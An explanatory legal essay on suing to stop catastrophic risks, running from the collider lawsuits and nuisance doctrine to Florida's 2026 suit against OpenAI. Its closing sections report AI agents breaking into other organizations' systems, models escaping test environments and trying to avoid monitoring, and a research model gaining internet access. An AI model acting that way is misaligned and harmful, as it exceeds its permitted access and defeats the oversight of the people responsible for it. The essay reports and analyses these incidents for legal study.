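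The German case produced much fuller reasoning. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometers from CERN, feared that the planet might have less than five years left. She wanted Germany, as a CERN member, to press for a limit on the collider's energy. The right to life in the German constitution obliges the state to protect people from dangers that others create, so she did not have to wait until she was harmed to sue.

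The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), Germany's constitutional court, declined to take up her complaint, but it stated a standard that favors people who fear a catastrophe. The court said that the greater the potential harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project might cause harm on an "apocalyptic" scale, current scientific knowledge must practically rule that out. If experts are discussing an intelligible way for such a catastrophe to happen, or cannot entirely exclude it, the state must take suitable precautions and end any participation of its own in the dangerous activity. The American standing tests have no such sliding scale.

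But a complainant first has to show that a danger exists. The court required her to address attempts to refute the warning, and to argue at an adequate technical level without contradicting established knowledge in the field. She also had to describe a chain of causes that others could check independently. Neither general distrust of modern physics nor a demand that the government disprove the warning met this standard. By her own account, nobody had yet published or worked out some of the ideas in her arguments, such as an "atto-quasar". A news report, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), translates the court's conclusion that she had failed to offer "a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

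The size of the feared harm did not excuse her from any of this. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people could stop any research project by inventing a warning to fit it. It contrasted her complaint with its earlier cases on nuclear power, in which everyone agreed that radiation could kill but disputed whether engineers could contain it. It also noted that even the scientists who took the black hole scenario seriously claimed only that nobody had refuted it.

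### How a judge could weigh physics she cannot follow

The collider cases ended before any judge had to weigh the danger, so Johnson's article works out how one could. American courts seldom issue an injunction against carelessness alone, because the injury may never happen, but they have the power to do so. Johnson's best precedent is a coal-mining case from 1946, *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* The company was removing the underground pillars of its mine in eastern Kentucky, and a railroad feared that the mountainside would slide onto its tracks. The trial judge refused to intervene because it would take a coincidence for a slide to hit a passing train. The appeals court reversed, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

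Taken literally, that sentence would forbid running the trains. The railroad also had much better evidence than Wagner did. The trial judge had found that some slipping was probable, and the experts were evenly divided on whether the danger existed.

To stop an activity before trial, a plaintiff needs a preliminary injunction. Johnson applies a version of the test under which the plaintiff must raise "serious questions" and show that the hardships tip sharply in the plaintiff's favor. The loss of the planet plainly outweighs a delay to physics, so the result depends on whether the questions are serious. (This probably makes the plaintiff's task look too easy. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible.)

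A judge cannot answer that by checking the equations, and relying on experts, as courts normally do, does not work well either. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come there to do research, so independent experts may be hard to find. Courts screen expert evidence partly by asking whether anyone can test the theory behind it, but the decisive test of this theory would be to run the collider. They also ask whether the scientific community accepts the theory, but the plaintiffs' complaint was that this community had misjudged the danger.

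Cost-benefit analysis is no more reliable, because the result depends on numbers that nobody knows. Johnson takes as an example Judge Richard Posner's estimate for an older collider on Long Island. Posner put the benefits at $2.1 billion, the costs at $1.7 billion, the chance of extinction at 1 in a million over ten years, and the loss at $500 trillion, which assumes $50,000 per life:

$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (1/1,000,000 × $500 trillion) = −$0.1 billion

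A court could reach any result it liked by choosing the inputs to a cost-benefit analysis. Johnson raises the benefits to $3.0 billion and lowers the value of a life to $35,000, which gives the project a net benefit of about $1.1 billion. Johnson appears to leave out Posner's doubling of the loss to allow for future generations, but including it still leaves a net benefit of about $950 million. At $5 million per life, a more usual figure, the expected loss alone is $30 billion.

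Johnson's solution is for the judge to examine how far the scientists' safety assessment deserves trust, instead of examining the physics. The judge would consider four possible sources of error:

- The underlying theory may be too new or too contested to rely on.
- The scientists may have made ordinary mistakes in their calculations, data or assumptions.
- Group loyalty or wishful thinking may have affected well-meaning people.
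- The assessors may have had something to gain.

Serious doubt about any one of these could justify an injunction. A court can investigate them by ordering the laboratory to hand over documents and by questioning its staff under oath.

CERN's safety case had weaknesses. In 1999, physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider might do so if space has extra dimensions. CERN then argued that any black holes would evaporate, until a respected physicist questioned the theory. Its 2008 argument relied partly on observations of eight white dwarf stars, five of them from a single paper. Five members of CERN's own theory division wrote its official safety report. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a later chapter by Johnson (2017), quotes one of them, John Ellis,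 calling the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion".

### The chance that the experts are wrong

Johnson takes the mathematical part of the argument from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the figure holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

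P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the expert's figure, P(X | A), is 1 in a billion. Journals in one large medical database have retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers, and Ord and colleagues think the share of papers that are flawed is higher. If P(not A) equals the retraction rate, and the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is 1 in 1,000, then the second term is 6 in 100 million. That is about 60 times the expert's figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

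This is a good reason not to take a figure like 1 in a billion at face value, but a judge can't use it to work out the real figure. The 1 in 1,000 is invented, and the result depends on it. A collider can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed.

Critics can fairly object that this reasoning would let any doomsday claim into court. Frontier research nearly always involves new theory and assessors who know one another, so Johnson's four inquiries would cast doubt on many harmless projects. Someone who invents a large enough catastrophe could then argue that even a tiny chance of it justifies an injunction. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who gets money by threatening an absurdly large harm. Johnson also worries that frivolous objectors could manipulate the courts.

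One reply is that a court can hear a claim without granting it. Johnson mainly wants judges to order disclosure and hear testimony before they decide, which costs much less than a shutdown. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment and AI, adds that the mugging objection hardly applies to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster "are very far from tiny". That second reply helps only AI plaintiffs and would not help a judge filter out claims like the atto-quasar.

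If courts adopted the German court's requirements, a plaintiff would have to describe a checkable mechanism and answer the main objections before a judge applied Johnson's four inquiries. Most claims about invented catastrophes would fail at that first stage. The judge would also have to consider how many people might die because of an injunction, since the research it stopped might have cured diseases. *Harris Stanley* offers little guidance on that, because only coal was at stake on the other side.

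### A harm that would fall on everyone

Federal courts reject "generalized grievances", which are complaints that a plaintiff shares with every other citizen. In *Schlesinger v. Reservists Committee to Stop the War* (1974), citizens argued that the Constitution forbids members of Congress from holding positions in the military reserves, as some then did. The U.S. Supreme Court held that harm to the interest all citizens share in having the government follow the Constitution is only an "injury in the abstract". Extinction would affect more people than any other harm, so it might seem to be the most general grievance possible.

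The Court removed most of that difficulty in *Federal Election Com'n v. Akins* (1998). A group of voters sued after the Federal Election Commission refused to make AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organization, disclose its donors and spending. The commission argued that the voters shared their grievance, a lack of information, with the whole electorate. Justice Breyer, writing for six justices, held that a widely shared harm can still be an injury in fact if it is concrete. The harm in cases like *Schlesinger* had been abstract as well as widely shared. Breyer's example of a shared but concrete harm was a mass tort that injures many people in the same way.

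*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) applied this to a global danger. Massachusetts wanted the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and argued that rising seas were taking its coastal land. Five justices found that the state had standing, relying on *Akins* for the point that climate risks matter no less to Massachusetts when others share them. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that global warming harms humanity at large and so does not fit the requirement of a particular injury.

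A plaintiff suing over AI risk can learn a good deal from these two cases. Death is a concrete and personal injury, even if everyone else would die too. In *Sancho*, physicists including two Nobel laureates told the appeals court that the plaintiffs had no particularized injury, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed their brief. The Ninth Circuit did not rely on that argument.

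But in *Massachusetts v. EPA* the sea had already covered some of the state's land, so the Court did not have to decide whether a purely future harm to everyone would be enough for standing. The majority also gave weight to the plaintiff's status as a state. *What's Left Standing?* (2007), a law review article, calls this "special solicitude" for states the most notable part of the opinion. A private citizen who fears a future catastrophe has neither advantage. The wide reach of the harm probably would not defeat such a plaintiff's suit, though some judges, like those in the Texas mask case, are wary of any risk that the whole public shares.

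### When the defendant admits the danger

CERN's safety group reported finding no risk from black holes or strangelets (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), but the evidence about AI includes public statements by leaders of AI companies that their technology might cause human extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement to that effect in 2023, and the nonprofits that sued in 2026 quote executives' warnings in their complaint.

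These admissions matter most when a court decides whether the fear is speculative. A judge would find it harder to rule that there is no "credible threat" when the defendant has itself described the threat, and the hearsay rule does not usually exclude a company's own statements when they are offered against it. Mank (2010), writing about *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, favors asking whether a threat is "realistic" rather than calculating probabilities, which would give the admissions even more weight. They might also satisfy the German court's requirement of a danger that experts discuss and cannot exclude. CERN could answer that cosmic rays have always produced similar collisions in the atmosphere without harm, but AI developers have no comparable natural record to cite for systems more capable than any that exist.

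However, the admissions are weaker evidence than they seem. Warnings about a product's power can also advertise it, and an executive may want regulation that burdens competitors. Most such statements concern AI in general, so they do not establish that a particular company's next model is dangerous. The point about expert error also applies differently, because allowing for error can hardly lower an estimate of 1 in a billion but can either lower or raise an estimate of 5 percent. If a forecaster's argument puts the risk at 5 percent and there is a 20 percent chance that the argument is flawed, the total risk could be anywhere from 4 to 24 percent.

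Executives' admissions about the risk do little to show that the harm is imminent. If an executive puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent, the harm is still far from "certainly impending". The admissions also don't make the injury more particular to any one plaintiff.

An AI plaintiff can show causation more easily than Wagner could in *Sancho*, where he was left suing a minority funder of the collider. The AI plaintiff can sue the developer itself, usually an American company without treaty immunity, but must still connect the danger to that developer rather than to its rivals.

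The executives' statements may even help the defense on redressability. Some have argued that if their company stopped, less careful competitors would take the lead. *Massachusetts v. EPA* allows a remedy that reduces only part of a danger. But a plaintiff who relies on an executive's warning about extinction will have to explain why the court should disbelieve the same executive about competitors.

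## Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services: stopping a public nuisance before it does harm

In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order that the owner of a chemical landfill close it and dig up everything the owner had buried there, even though the disasters the neighbors feared had not happened. A judge in Macoupin County had issued the order in August 1978, after a 104-day trial on whether the danger was real. None of the collider cases reached a trial on that question.

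SCA Services ran the landfill on 130 acres, most inside the village limits. The landfill took in cyanide, arsenic, mercury, pesticides and PCBs, a class of toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment. Workers packed nearly all of the waste in steel drums and covered it with clay in trenches about 15 feet deep. The state's environmental agency had licensed the site and issued a separate permit for each delivery, 185 by the start of the trial. The company's site manager agreed that the drums would not hold their contents forever, so safety depended on the dense soil underneath.

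The plaintiffs' experts described several ways the chemicals could escape. Before the site opened, the company's tests had found the soil's permeability fairly close to the limit that the state agency later suggested for such sites. Samples its experts took after the opening had a permeability 9 to 700 times that limit. The landfill also lay above an abandoned coal mine. Nolan Augenbaugh, a professor of mining engineering, found that the ground half a mile away had started to sink and crack. He poured green dye into one crack, and within 25 minutes it came out in a trench ten feet away. He expected similar cracks to open under the landfill and let in water, which would carry the chemicals out.

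Arthur Zahalsky, a biochemist, thought the chemicals might also catch fire or explode. He could not say when, how badly, or by exactly what formula, but he described one possible sequence involving materials the company had put together in trench No. 3. A reaction between degreasers and phenolic waste would ignite paint sludge, which would set fire to liquid PCBs. The company's experts called this impossible. One of them had told the court, wrongly, that there was no groundwater beneath the site. Without trying to settle the chemistry, the justices found the plaintiffs' experts "at least as plausible" as the company's and left the trial judge's findings in place.

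The plaintiffs won without a scientific consensus, which is encouraging for someone suing over AI. But Zahalsky's sequence involved particular chemicals in a particular trench, the kind of checkable mechanism that the German court found missing from the collider complaint. An AI plaintiff would need something similarly specific, such as test results showing that the defendant's model evaded its safeguards.

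An AI developer would point out that Wilsonville involved present harm as well as future harm. Residents had testified to dust and smells that gave them headaches, nausea and burning eyes, and trucks had spilled toxic liquid on the main street. The justices said that dust and odors alone would not justify closing the site, but they considered them together with the other evidence. They also remarked that a nuisance already existed and only the damage was still to come.

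### A license did not protect the landfill

SCA argued that the courts should have deferred to the agencies that had approved the site. The justices refused because the state agency had relied on company data that the trial had shown to be wrong. Illinois Issues (1981), a magazine on state affairs, reported that the waste industry nationwide followed the case. The state legislature later banned hazardous waste sites above mines, but the ban did not apply to existing sites. The court thus used nuisance law against a danger that the regulators had underestimated and the legislature had not yet addressed.

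A regulator of frontier AI would also depend heavily on what developers report about their own models. If a plaintiff could show that a company's safety tests were badly wrong, an Illinois court might give little weight to official approval based on those tests. Courts elsewhere can be more deferential, and in some states a nuisance claim fails if the legislature has authorized the activity.

The remedy is harder to apply to AI. The justices called SCA's service "valuable and necessary" and objected to where the company provided it, since the waste could go to a safer site. Moving a data center would not make a dangerous model safer, so a court would have to decide whether the company should train the model at all, or with what safeguards. The justices also said an injunction should be no broader than necessary to protect the plaintiff, which favors an order for specific safeguards over a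 general halt. Carrying out an order can also be dangerous. The federal Environmental Protection Agency warned that digging up the drums could cause some of the leaks, fires and explosions that the villagers feared. The justices upheld the order anyway and made SCA responsible for doing the work carefully.

### Dangerous probability and Justice Ryan's sliding scale

An anticipatory nuisance is one that a court stops before it has done harm. SCA argued that the trial judge had considered how bad the harm might be but not how likely it was, and that a court could act only if there was a "dangerous probability" of injury. That phrase comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow the *Restatement*, but it does not bind them.

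The justices accepted that test and held that the plaintiffs had met it, because it was "highly probable" that the site would cause substantial injury. They did not say whether a lower probability could be dangerous. In ordinary speech it could if the harm were severe enough, as with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a plane crash. But the justices also quoted a leading treatise, which says that if harm is merely "uncertain or contingent", a court may leave the plaintiff to sue after it happens.

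Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but wrote separately because he thought a court should require a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is grave and a higher one when it is slight, according to LexPlug's *The Village of Wilsonville et al. v. SCA Services, Inc*, a study aid for law students, and other accounts of the case. The Illinois Appellate Court had already reasoned this way when it heard the case in 1979. It relied on the catastrophic nature of the harm and did not require proof that the harm would necessarily follow. It drew on a comment in the *Restatement* that the more serious the threatened harm is, the less justification there is for treating it as too remote.

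The difference is easiest to see with two invented cases. One activity has a 60 percent chance of doing $1 million of harm, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm:

- 0.6 × $1 million = $600,000
- 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

The expected harm from the second activity is more than 1,600 times that of the first. But a court that stops an activity only when harm is more likely than not would stop the first and allow the second. A "highly probable" test is, if anything, harder to meet.

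This problem arises when a court requires the disaster itself to be more likely than not. The ordinary standard of proof in civil cases is also "more likely than not", but it does not cause the problem. A plaintiff can meet that standard by showing that a 1 in 1,000 danger probably exists, as an engineer might do for a faulty dam.

If money were all that mattered, a court would issue an order whenever the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost. Let p be the probability of harm, h the size of the harm, and c the cost of the order, including the benefits that it sacrifices. For an order that removes the whole danger, the condition is p × h > c, or

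p > c / h

The required probability falls as the harm grows, which is what Ryan wanted. Suppose stopping the first activity costs $500,000 and stopping the second costs $500 million.

| | Smaller harm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 60% | 0.1% |
| Harm if it happens | $1 million | $1 trillion |
| Cost of the order | $500,000 | $500 million |
| Probability needed under p > c / h | 50% | 0.05% |
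| More-likely-than-not test | Stop | Allow |
| Sliding scale | Stop | Stop |

In the first column, both tests require a probability of about 50 percent only because the order costs half as much as the harm. The thresholds move further apart as the harm grows relative to the cost of preventing it.

A sliding scale makes errors in estimating the chance of catastrophe more important. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is only $100 million, and the order costs $400 million more than it saves. If the true chance is 1 in 100, refusing the order forgoes a net benefit of $9.5 billion. Experts' estimates of catastrophic risk from AI differ by more than this factor of 100. Because of rival developers, an order against one company might also remove only a fifth of the danger. Its benefit would then fall from $1 billion to $200 million, less than the order costs.

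A fixed threshold spares judges these calculations, which is probably part of its appeal, but it ignores the worst harms. Smith (2005), in *Re-Validating The Doctrine of Anticipatory Nuisance*, argues that courts should weigh both the probability and the magnitude of an injury, and that legislatures should define more precisely what a plaintiff must prove. The second suggestion matters as much as the first because neither Ryan nor the *Restatement* offered a formula, so a judge who accepts the sliding scale still has to decide how low a probability it allows.

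### How other courts treat a nuisance that has not happened yet

Most courts require a high probability of harm, and some require near certainty. An Arizona appeals court adopted "highly probable" as its standard in 1975, and a Tennessee appeals court required in 1989 that the harm be imminent and certain. In *Duff v. Morgantown Energy Associates* (1992), West Virginia's highest court required conclusive evidence of an imminent danger unless the activity was a nuisance in all circumstances. The 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe considered earlier would fail all of these tests. It might pass Ryan's test, but his opinion is a concurrence, so it does not bind even Illinois judges.

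Illinois courts have stopped an activity before it began. In *Nickels v. Burnett* (2003), landowners near Hinckley sued to block a facility for 8,000 hogs three days after the state gave permission to build it, and the Illinois Appellate Court sided with them. So a plaintiff in Illinois does not have to wait until a nuisance exists, as it already did in Wilsonville. But the effects of thousands of hogs on nearby air and water are well known, and the landowners had extensive evidence of them, while nobody has comparable experience of the next AI model.

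A nuisance claim based on fear alone is even weaker. In *Smith v. ConocoPhillips Pipeline Co.* (2015), landowners near a pipeline leak claimed that the risk of contamination had lowered the value of their property. Faulk (2015), a defense lawyer, reports in *Eighth Circuit Properly Rejects “Fear of Nuisance” Suit Arising from Pipeline Leak* that the federal appeals court threw out the claim because it rested on fear of pollution from a neighboring tract.

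Even a plaintiff who proves a nuisance may not get an injunction. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), a cement plant near Albany was damaging its neighbors' land with dust and blasting. New York's highest court let the plant keep running if it paid them permanent damages, since the owner had invested more than $45 million in it and employed over 300 people. AI developers have invested far more. But a judge following *Boomer* would have to set damages for a catastrophe that no company could pay for, so that compromise is not really available.

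### Who may sue over a public nuisance

A private nuisance interferes with someone's use of land. The *Restatement* defines a public nuisance as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public". To decide whether an interference is unreasonable, courts mainly consider whether the conduct significantly interferes with public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience, whether a statute or regulation forbids it, and whether it has a lasting effect on the public right that the defendant knows or should know about.

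Public nuisance fits catastrophic risk better than negligence does. The *Restatement*'s examples include storing explosives in the middle of a city, which is a nuisance before anything explodes. A plaintiff could argue that developing a dangerous model is similar. The company would reply that, unlike the danger of explosives, the danger of its model is disputed.

The right must also belong to the public as a whole. The rights to clean air and open roads qualify, but the right not to be assaulted belongs to each person separately, even if many people are assaulted. An AI system that helps a thief steal from a thousand bank accounts probably interferes with a thousand private rights. A released pathogen or a failed power grid would be much closer to traditional public nuisance cases.

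Public officials can sue on behalf of the public. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co.* (1907), Georgia sued over smelter fumes drifting across its border and killing its forests and crops. The state owned little of the land, but the Supreme Court held that it could protect the air over its territory, and granted an injunction.

A private plaintiff who wants damages must show a special injury, meaning harm of a different kind from what the rest of the public suffers. English judges first allowed such suits in 1536, and American courts still disagree about which injuries qualify. In 1939, Oregon's highest court let commercial fishermen sue over pollution that killed salmon and rotted their nets, because most citizens never fished in the river. In 2018, Arizona's highest court refused to let the Hopi Tribe sue over a ski resort's use of treated wastewater to make snow on mountains the tribe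 holds sacred. The judges held that the religious importance of public land did not make the tribe's injury special.

The *Restatement* has a looser rule for injunctions and would also let someone sue as a representative of the public, but many courts still require a special injury. This is a serious obstacle for a private person who fears human extinction, since everyone would suffer the same injury. Federal standing law is less strict, because the Supreme Court held in *Akins* that a concrete harm can support standing even if it is widely shared. The special-injury rule therefore helps states and cities more than anyone else, which matters for the public nuisance counts that Florida and a group of nonprofits filed against AI companies in 2026.

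### Opioids, lead paint and other lawful products

Cities and states have tried for decades to use public nuisance law against companies that sold harmful products. The largest effort concerns opioids, the addictive painkillers behind an epidemic of overdoses. Public nuisance claims were central to some 3,000 suits by state and local governments, according to *Oklahoma court overturns $465M opioid ruling against Johnson & Johnson* (Miller, 2021).

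A trial judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million because its misleading marketing had helped to cause the opioid epidemic. The Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned that ruling by five votes to one, holding that the state's public nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling prescription opioids. One reason, which Network for Public Health Law's *Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson* quotes, was that the company had no control over the drugs once it had sold them to distributors. Another was that the state's theory would create "unlimited and unprincipled liability for product manufacturers" (quoted in *Okla. High Court Erases J&J's $465M Opioid Defeat*, a 2021 notice from O'Melveny, the company's lawyers).

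The argument about control applies differently depending on how a developer releases its AI model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, block some uses, and change or withdraw the model at any time. Johnson & Johnson could do none of this with a pill in someone's medicine cabinet. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is much more like the drug company, because anyone can download a copy and run it without supervision. The Oklahoma approach may therefore protect the developers who have given up the most control.

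It may not apply to a danger that arises before any sale. If a model escapes from a company's test environment, or causes harm while only staff are using it, the company has carried on a hazardous activity on its own premises, as SCA did in Wilsonville, without selling a product to anyone. A plaintiff worried about loss of control can frame the case that way, but the product cases are more likely to be an obstacle for a plaintiff worried about criminals misusing a released model.

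Ohio's highest court reached a similar result in 2024 on different grounds. Two counties had won a $650 million judgment against the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart for filling suspicious opioid prescriptions. A federal appeals court asked the Ohio court whether state law allowed such claims. It answered that the Ohio Product Liability Act abolishes public nuisance claims based on the sale of a product, even when the plaintiff seeks money to clean up the problem instead of compensation. So classifying an AI model as a "product" under Ohio law would make it easier for an injured person to use strict liability, but could prevent a county from bringing a nuisance suit.

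Courts in California have ruled the opposite way. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they, or firms they had taken over, had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it poisoned children. The court ordered them to pay into a fund to find and remove the paint, and they later settled for $305 million. Rhode Island's highest court had rejected a very similar claim in 2008, holding that lead paint in private homes did not interfere with a public right and that the makers no longer controlled it. In 2022, a federal judge in San Francisco also held Walgreens liable for a public nuisance because its pharmacists had filled opioid prescriptions without proper checks.

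The lead paint fund is a useful model for unrealized risk because much of the money the companies paid was for removing paint that had not yet poisoned anyone. A court could in principle order an AI developer to pay for safeguards in the same way. However, the plaintiffs in *ConAgra* could point to many children with lead in their blood, and they had to prove that the companies knew about the danger when they promoted the paint. AI executives' public warnings would help prove that developers knew of the danger, but there is not yet any evidence of harm comparable to the blood tests.

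### Displacement by federal law

States have also used nuisance law against climate change, the closest existing example of a global danger with many contributors. Eight states, New York City and three land trusts asked a federal court to cap the carbon dioxide emissions of five power companies, which together produced about 2.5 percent of the world's total. They sued under federal common law, a small body of rules that federal judges have made for problems such as pollution crossing state lines.

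In *American Electric Power Co. v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court split four to four on standing, which left in place a lower court's ruling that the plaintiffs could sue. It then unanimously rejected their claim. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the Clean Air Act had displaced federal common law on carbon dioxide emissions from power plants, because Congress had put the Environmental Protection Agency in charge of regulating them. It did not matter whether the agency had set any limits. She added that an expert agency is better placed than individual judges to decide how much pollution to allow, since judges cannot commission studies or consult the public on draft rules.

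Congress has not passed a comparable statute for frontier AI, so an AI plaintiff does not face this barrier yet. A federal law could create it immediately, even if the regulator did very little. Even without one, the plaintiff would have to persuade a federal judge to extend the common law of interstate pollution to software, which few judges are likely to do. State nuisance law is a more promising basis for a suit, and a federal statute does not override it as easily.

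Regulation also affects whether such suits are a good idea. *Litigating Catastrophe*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that litigation reduces catastrophic risk when no regulatory scheme addresses the risk, the defendant is creating it, and the suit targets its underlying cause. In the opposite circumstances, a suit may increase the danger. A suit to make a developer contain its models would be against the party creating the risk and would target the underlying cause. But the first condition, that no regulatory scheme addresses the risk, becomes harder to meet as more states regulate frontier AI.

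A case now before the Supreme Court concerns how far state nuisance law can reach a global problem. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Suncor and ExxonMobil in 2018 over the local costs of climate change, and Colorado's highest court let the suit go ahead in 2025. The National Constitution Center's *Climate change lawsuit to kick off Supreme Court's next term* explains that the Colorado judges saw it as a case about deception and fossil fuel production, not a direct attempt to regulate emissions.

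The companies asked the Supreme Court to rule that federal law bars such claims, and the federal government supports them. The justices took the case in February 2026 and added the question of whether they have jurisdiction, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*. Justice Samuel Alito withdrew in September. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* (2026) reported that the other eight heard nearly two hours of argument on October 5. Drugmand (2026) wrote in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* that some of them seemed skeptical of the companies' broad constitutional arguments. The Climate Litigation Database listed no decision by late October. The law firm Jenner & Block expects one by mid-2027, according to its analysis *Supreme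 Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case*.

More than two dozen similar suits may depend on the outcome, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026). The Court's reasoning could matter more for AI than which side wins. A ruling that the Clean Air Act bars Boulder's claims would have little effect on AI developers, who have no equivalent statute to rely on. But if the justices hold that the Constitution reserves national and global problems for federal law, developers could use the same argument against any state court that tried to restrict a model used around the world. The justices could also split four to four or decide that they lack jurisdiction, and either outcome would leave the Colorado decision standing without settling the question for other states.

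A victory for Boulder would not give AI plaintiffs everything they need. Boulder wants money for costs that it says climate change has already imposed, and the Colorado judges allowed its suit partly because it did not try to control emissions directly. A state that asks a judge to halt the training of an AI model is trying to control the activity directly, before the state has incurred any costs.

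## Florida v. OpenAI: a state as plaintiff

On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office called it the first suit by a state against the company. It began as a consumer protection case about harm that ChatGPT had allegedly already done. On September 28, the state also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails, which made the case partly about harm that has not yet happened.

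### Ten counts, mostly about past harm

In its *Complaint*, the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) brought ten counts under Florida law in a state court in Highlands County. Four rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection statute. Not all of the ten counts require the state to prove that anyone has been harmed.

| Count | Claim | Must harm have happened already? |
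|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfair practices | Not always |
| 2 | Unconscionable practices (very one-sided terms) | No |
| 3 | Deceptive practices | No |
| 4 | Collecting young children's data against federal privacy rules | No |
| 5–6 | Negligence and gross negligence | Yes |
| 7–8 | Strict product liability (defective design, failure to warn) | Yes |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | Yes |
| 10 | Public nuisance | Usually |

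To prove a deceptive practice, the state has to show that OpenAI made claims likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It does not have to prove damage, the element that defeats a negligence claim over a risk that has not yet caused harm. But OpenAI could obey an order against deception just by warning people more clearly. It would also be hard to show that the company hid the danger of extinction, because Altman has discussed it in public since 2015.

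Most of the complaint concerns people who have already died or suffered. A gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in 2025, and Florida alleges that ChatGPT answered his questions as he prepared. The state also links ChatGPT to the killing of two University of South Florida graduate students, to several suicides, and to the death of a Texas teenager who had asked it about mixing drugs. It alleges that other users fell into delusions and that ChatGPT encouraged them. Several of these people lived outside Florida, so their cases are evidence of how the product behaves rather than injuries to Floridians.

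Catastrophic risk is only a small part of the complaint. A court can decide whether a design is defective by weighing the product's dangers against its benefits. Florida lists "the extinction of humanity" among the dangers that the defendants have acknowledged, then turns to dangers it calls more immediate, such as advice about self-harm.

Florida asked for damages, including punitive damages, and for permanent orders against misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and against collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. It did not ask the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models.

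The state also wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation of the trade practices act. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. Penalties like these can deter a company before anyone is hurt, but they grow with the number of customers rather than the danger. A model OpenAI is still testing in-house has no customers, so it might lead to no penalties, however dangerous it is.

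### AI agents in other people's systems

By September the state had a new kind of evidence, that several of OpenAI's AI agents had entered other organizations' systems during 2026. Agents are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models* (Stan, 2026) lists the incidents that the state cited, including a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and an attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Agents also tried to hack US government websites, and one got into an Australian portal for health statistics. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not always know what its agents were doing at the time.

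The state also relied on a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including models escaping test environments and trying to avoid monitoring. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, add that the incidents vary in severity and that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. The total alone is weak evidence of danger because it may include many failed attempts and trivial cases.

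In the June complaint, the danger came mainly from what people did after talking to ChatGPT. The agent incidents raise the question of whether OpenAI can control its own systems. They resemble a mild version of the escaped worm that van der Merwe and colleagues imagined. They also give Florida a record of actual failures that a court can examine, which the opponents of the Large Hadron Collider never had. But the record doesn't show how a breach of a statistics portal would lead to a catastrophe, so Florida would need experts to explain that.

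### "Tie them to the mast"

The September motion asks for a temporary injunction, an order that would last until the court decides the case. Besides the limit on new models, the state wants OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop the chatbot from imitating a person or prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

The state's lawyers called the request rare because the defendants had publicly endorsed it. They wrote that OpenAI and Altman had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", like Ulysses, whose sailors bound him so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, said Altman could join the request if he meant what he had said about slowing down.

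OpenAI's call for limits will make it harder for the company to tell a judge that limits are unnecessary or against the public interest. But it can support a law without consenting to a court order. OpenAI replied that it wants policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company", and a company can consistently want a rule that binds all its competitors while objecting to being the only one that has to follow it. The endorsement is also not evidence that OpenAI broke Florida law.

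OpenAI paused training of its most capable models at about the same time, but not because of the motion. Walker and Lotz reported on the day of the motion that OpenAI had already announced the pause, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI says it paused because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

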